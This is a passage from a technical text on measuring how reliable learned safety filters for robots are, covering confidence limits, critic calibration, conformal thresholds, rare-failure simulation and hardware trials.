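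The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Episodes that use the same trained policy share its flaws, so they provide less evidence about the training method than the same number of independent trials would. *Agile But Safe* (2024), a study of a fast four-legged robot, tested policies from three training seeds over 10,000 simulated episodes. The collision rate averaged 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points between policies. For a single policy, 10,000 episodes would give a standard error of about 0.2 points. Almost all the uncertainty about the method therefore comes from having only three seeds, and a standard 95% interval for its average collision rate runs from zero to about 13%.

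If a manufacturer will copy one frozen policy onto every robot, it can test that policy alone and count each episode as a trial. If it will retrain the policy for each robot, it needs to know how much the results vary between training runs. A common correction for $m$ episodes per seed is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of episodes and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes from the same seed. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the 60 test episodes per task that Jang and colleagues ran with four seeds would be worth about 16 independent trials. A record without failures would then leave an upper limit of 17% instead of 5%.

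Trials on one physical robot can also be correlated, for example if a camera has slipped or the battery is low throughout a session. Spreading the trials over several days reduces this correlation.

### Testing the critic's probabilities

A calibration test compares the critic's estimated failure probabilities with how often the robot fails. A low failure count alone doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because the policy may be safe for other reasons.

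The tester records the critic's prediction at one randomly chosen step in each episode and lets the frozen policy continue for as many steps as the prediction covers. They then group similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its runs that failed. For a discounted critic, a failed run counts as $\gamma^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps to the failure, and a run without a failure counts as 0. The average of these values across the group should match the average prediction.

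Suppose 10,000 episodes give the following results:

| Predicted risk | Episodes | Average prediction | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 9,000 | 0.2% | 90 | 1.0% |
| 1% to 10% | 800 | 4% | 40 | 5% |
| 10% to 50% | 150 | 25% | 36 | 24% |
| Above 50% | 50 | 80% | 41 | 82% |

The states that the critic rates as safest lead to failure five times as often as it predicts, and they account for 90 of the 207 failures. The average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by group size, is still only 0.8 percentage points. A filter would let the robot continue in all of the states rated safest, so this group needs the closest check and the most data. If it had only 500 episodes, the critic would predict a single failure, and a tester could easily miss a true rate twice as high.

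The test should include actions that the filter accepted, because training steers the policy towards actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Testing rejected actions means carrying them out, which is safe only in a simulator. The tester can also restart a simulator from the same state hundreds of times to measure that state's failure probability directly.

Even a critic that separates safe states from unsafe ones may not prevent failures. In a simulated car test by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter misclassified an unsafe state as safe in only 0.3% of all cases. But their learned fallback policy failed from 10 of 250 starting states in which a perfect controller always avoids failure.

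A designer also can't read every threshold as a tolerated failure rate. Shithil and Liu chose theirs using 50 successful and 50 failed validation runs. For the USB task, this gave a risk threshold of 0.65, which separates good runs from bad ones in that evenly split set. The exact values mattered little on this task, since changing both the risk and uncertainty thresholds by 20% altered the success rate by less than 5%.

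### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration can limit how often a filter misses dangerous actions, even if the critic's scores are not accurate probabilities. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to filters that judge actions from a compressed representation of camera images. The designer collects risk scores for $n$ dangerous actions not used in training. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest of these scores, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down, and the filter refuses any action that scores at least this high.

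With 99 dangerous actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new dangerous action then has at most a 5% chance of passing. The method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ examples, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit.

This works for any critic, but a poor one will refuse many safe actions. Mootz and colleagues attribute some of these refusals to representations that mix safe and dangerous situations. They group similar representations and actions into cells and measure the share of safe examples that fall in a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe examples to block every recorded dangerous one. In their navigation task, a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels produced the lowest share, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

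The limit applies to one dangerous action at a time, so the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of dangerous actions in an episode. The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. A filter can also make the calibration data unrepresentative by changing where the robot goes.

In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) point out that robot data violate the usual statistical assumption because each state depends on earlier states and commands. They therefore use a version of conformal risk control that reweights the data. They also argue that robots working near people need a safety probability for each time step, because a limit on average violations over time is too weak.

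Some conformal guarantees limit only false alarms. Seo and colleagues set their uncertainty threshold using only familiar runs, 30 of them in their physical experiment, so their guarantee limits how often the filter wrongly treats a familiar run as unfamiliar. It doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar dangers that the filter misses.

### A threshold that adapts while the robot runs

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold during use with a method called Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi). Their filter learns a safety value $Q$, which is higher for safer actions and should be negative when failure is inevitable. At each step, the program does the following:

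1. After the robot acts, it uses the new camera image to compute a second estimate of the last action's safety, with the formula that supplied targets during training.
2. It records how far the original prediction exceeded the second estimate, or zero if it didn't.
3. It sets a safety margin $q$ that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the recorded errors stay within.
4. It lets the task policy act only if the predicted value of its next action exceeds a threshold that includes $q$. Otherwise, the learned safe policy takes over.

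The program updates $\alpha_t$ after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a learning rate. With their settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an excessive error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the margin. Any other step raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five has an excessive error.

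The guarantee is that the long-run share of such errors approaches $\alpha$. Over a finite run of $T$ steps, it differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, up to 23% of the steps in a 600-step run can have excessive errors, and all of those steps can come just before a collision.

These errors also measure only whether the learned value agrees with its own later estimate. If the critic wrongly rates a whole region as safe, both estimates are high and the program records no error. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their result a soft safety guarantee and do not assume that the fallback policy is safe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead compares the state the model predicted with the state it infers from the next observation. It then uses the lowest safety value among the states within the observed error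 range. The comparison can reveal that the model predicts motion badly, but the safety value may still be wrong.

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car whose speed and steering changed at random at every step. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps, the learned value fell below the safety limit on an average of 2.4 steps, compared with 3.4 for a filter with a fixed threshold. In a harder driving task with 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the count fell from 140 to 36. With either filter, the car reached about 1.2 goals per run, compared with 5.9 without one. The step counts come from the learned value, so they don't give a collision rate.

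### Estimating very rare failures in simulation

If a robot fails in 1 of every 100,000 episodes, ordinary simulation needs about 10 million episodes to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate. Engineers use two main techniques to reduce the number of episodes needed.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous disturbances more common and corrects for it afterwards. The program draws disturbances $x$ from a harsher distribution $q$ and weights each failure by its true likelihood $p$:

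$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[\text{failure}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a robot falls whenever a normally distributed push is more than four standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 32,000 episodes. If the program shifts the average push to that limit, half the simulated episodes end in a fall, and each fall gets a weight of 0.0003 or less. A thousand such episodes estimate the fall probability with a standard error of about 7% of its value. Without the shift, the same precision would take around 7 million episodes.

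*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports that researchers have used importance sampling for autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance, and it adds error guarantees for a limited number of samples. Choosing the harsher distribution to sample from is the hard part in practice. For example, a program that only makes pushes stronger may never simulate a fall on a wet floor.

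*Subset simulation* divides a rare failure into a chain of more common events. For a walking robot, these could be a tilt of more than 15 degrees, then 25, and so on up to a fall. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of each later event given the one before:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(F_1)\prod_{l=2}^{L} P(F_l \mid F_{l-1})$$

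The program runs a batch of episodes and keeps the tenth with the largest tilt. The smallest tilt in that group becomes the first limit. The program makes small random changes to the disturbances in those episodes, runs them again and keeps the ones that still exceed the limit. It then repeats the process with a higher limit. If one run in ten exceeds each limit, five levels reach a probability of 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 episodes per level, that takes about 5,000 episodes, although the altered runs resemble one another and so provide less information than independent ones.

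The method needs a graded measure of danger, which a safety critic's score could provide. An inaccurate score would make the estimate less efficient, but the formula holds only if the last event is the real failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at any level can make the estimate badly wrong.

Subset simulation can also be inaccurate when there are several kinds of failure, as Kanjilal and Bect (2026) explain in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*. If most of the early near-failures are forward stumbles, the later levels may contain no sideways slips, and the failure estimate will omit them. Their version of the method keeps samples in several directions at each level.

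Both techniques estimate how often the simulated robot fails. If the simulated floor is less slippery than the real one, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 will be wrong for the real robot, however precise it is.

### Filters on physical robots

Several hardware studies use a learned safety estimate only to filter actions. Nakamura and colleagues had a Franka robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They chose a weak policy that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter, and in three of those four it spilled a single sweet. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about 3% of the time. The upper limit on the filtered spill rate is still 51%. A better policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter's training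 data included 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, ten times the number of runs in each test.

Seo and colleagues tested their filter on the game of Jenga, in which an arm pulls a block from a tower. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed in 8% of the replays with their filter and 82% with one that ignored uncertainty. The upper confidence limit on the collapse rate with their filter is about 17%. These rates measure how often a filter misses a known failure, which differs from the failure rate in normal play. If an unfiltered policy knocked the tower over in 10% of games and the filter missed 8% of those cases, the tower would collapse in 0.8% of games, plus any in which the filter itself caused the collapse.

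*Agile But Safe* allows a direct comparison between a safety limit applied during training and a filter added afterwards. In the filter version, a running policy learns to reach a goal, with penalties for collisions. A network then learns from 200,000 simulated episodes to predict when this finished policy will fail, and a recovery policy takes over when the predicted danger is too high. The alternative applies the limit while training the running policy, using a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives the simulated results among dense obstacles.

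| Method | Success | Collision | Time ran out | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Limit during training | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Filter | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Both | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

The filter reduced collisions more than the training limit did and slowed the robot less. Using both resulted in the fewest collisions, but the robot failed to finish in more than a quarter of episodes.

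On a physical Unitree Go1, the filtered robot succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each of three sites. The policy trained with a limit was safer but slower than the basic policy, and the filtered robot was both safer and faster than the policy trained with a limit. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%, and even one collision in 30 runs would be consistent with a rate of up to 15%.

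### Critics that shaped training

There is less hardware evidence for critics that shaped the policy. The Jackal robot trained with TRC avoided collisions in all ten runs, which again leaves an upper limit of 26% on the collision probability. The da Vinci experiments with Recovery RL and the USB experiments by Shithil and Liu counted failures during learning and combined the critic with a recovery policy. The UR3 test used EigenSafe's scores only to choose among actions.

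Among the studies from October 2026, *FAITH* comes closest to a hardware test of training with a learned filter. Its humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, kept its balance after a light push while avoiding nearby boxes. *FAITH* gives no failure counts for these demonstrations and does not measure the effects of sensor noise or control delays. Ju and colleagues report results only for a simulated quadruped.

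None of these hardware tests comes near the 299 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1%.

### When conditions differ from training

A failure rate measured in a test applies to the test's mix of conditions. Suppose a robot completes 280 runs on a dry floor and 19 on a wet one without a fall. Together, these runs support a failure rate below 1% for a robot that meets wet floors equally rarely. The wet-floor runs alone support only a rate below about 15% on wet floors, so the tester should report each condition separately.

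Seo and colleagues varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks in their simulated block-lifting task. The table shows the share of runs that failed for a policy trained by reinforcement learning and for one trained by imitation.

| Policy and filter | Standard blocks | Changed blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no filter | 41% | 52% |
| With a filter that ignores uncertainty | 30% | 49% |
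| With a filter that checks uncertainty | 20% | 22% |
| Imitation, no filter | 44% | 58% |
| With a filter that ignores uncertainty | 51% | 62% |
| With a filter that checks uncertainty | 15% | 31% |

The check for unfamiliar situations preserved most of the protection for the first policy, but failures doubled for the second. Without the check, the filter did not protect the imitation policy and may have made it less safe. A filter therefore needs to be tested with the policy it will protect.

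A safety filter that tolerates changes in appearance can still fail when the physics changes. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a known unsafe motion with unfamiliar bags and a different tabletop. Their filter prevented spills when only the bag's colour or the background changed. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, although with one of them it intervened before the spill. The researchers suggest that the image encoder recognised the bags as similar, but the model of how bags move did not generalise to them.

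Training under varied conditions can help. The simulator for *Agile But Safe* randomly changed the robot's mass by up to 1.5 kg, varied the ground friction, and added sensor noise and random motor torques. When trained without the random torques, the physical robot hit its head on the ground while running. With the full training, the robot carried 12 kg, which is equal to its own weight and eight times the largest load added in training, and ran on icy snow. These were demonstrations without trial counts, so they don't give a failure rate for heavy loads or slippery ground.

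A safety critic may not prevent collisions with objects that the sensors miss. The filtered Go1's only collision in a dim corridor happened because the vision network did not detect an object. Its safety estimate was also trained only on stationary obstacles, so an object moving too fast for the recovery policy to respond may still hit the robot.

A robot can also stop when its filter may be unreliable. Seo and colleagues added a rule that halts the arm if even the fallback action leads to a highly uncertain prediction. In the Jenga setup, the arm kept working when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

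Another option is to add changed conditions to the calibration data, as *SAFECAST* (2026) does for a failure detector on robots that follow visual and verbal instructions. This improved detection in simulation and on physical Franka arms. The formal guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrary new conditions, and detection may get worse when a disturbance is unlike any in the calibration data.
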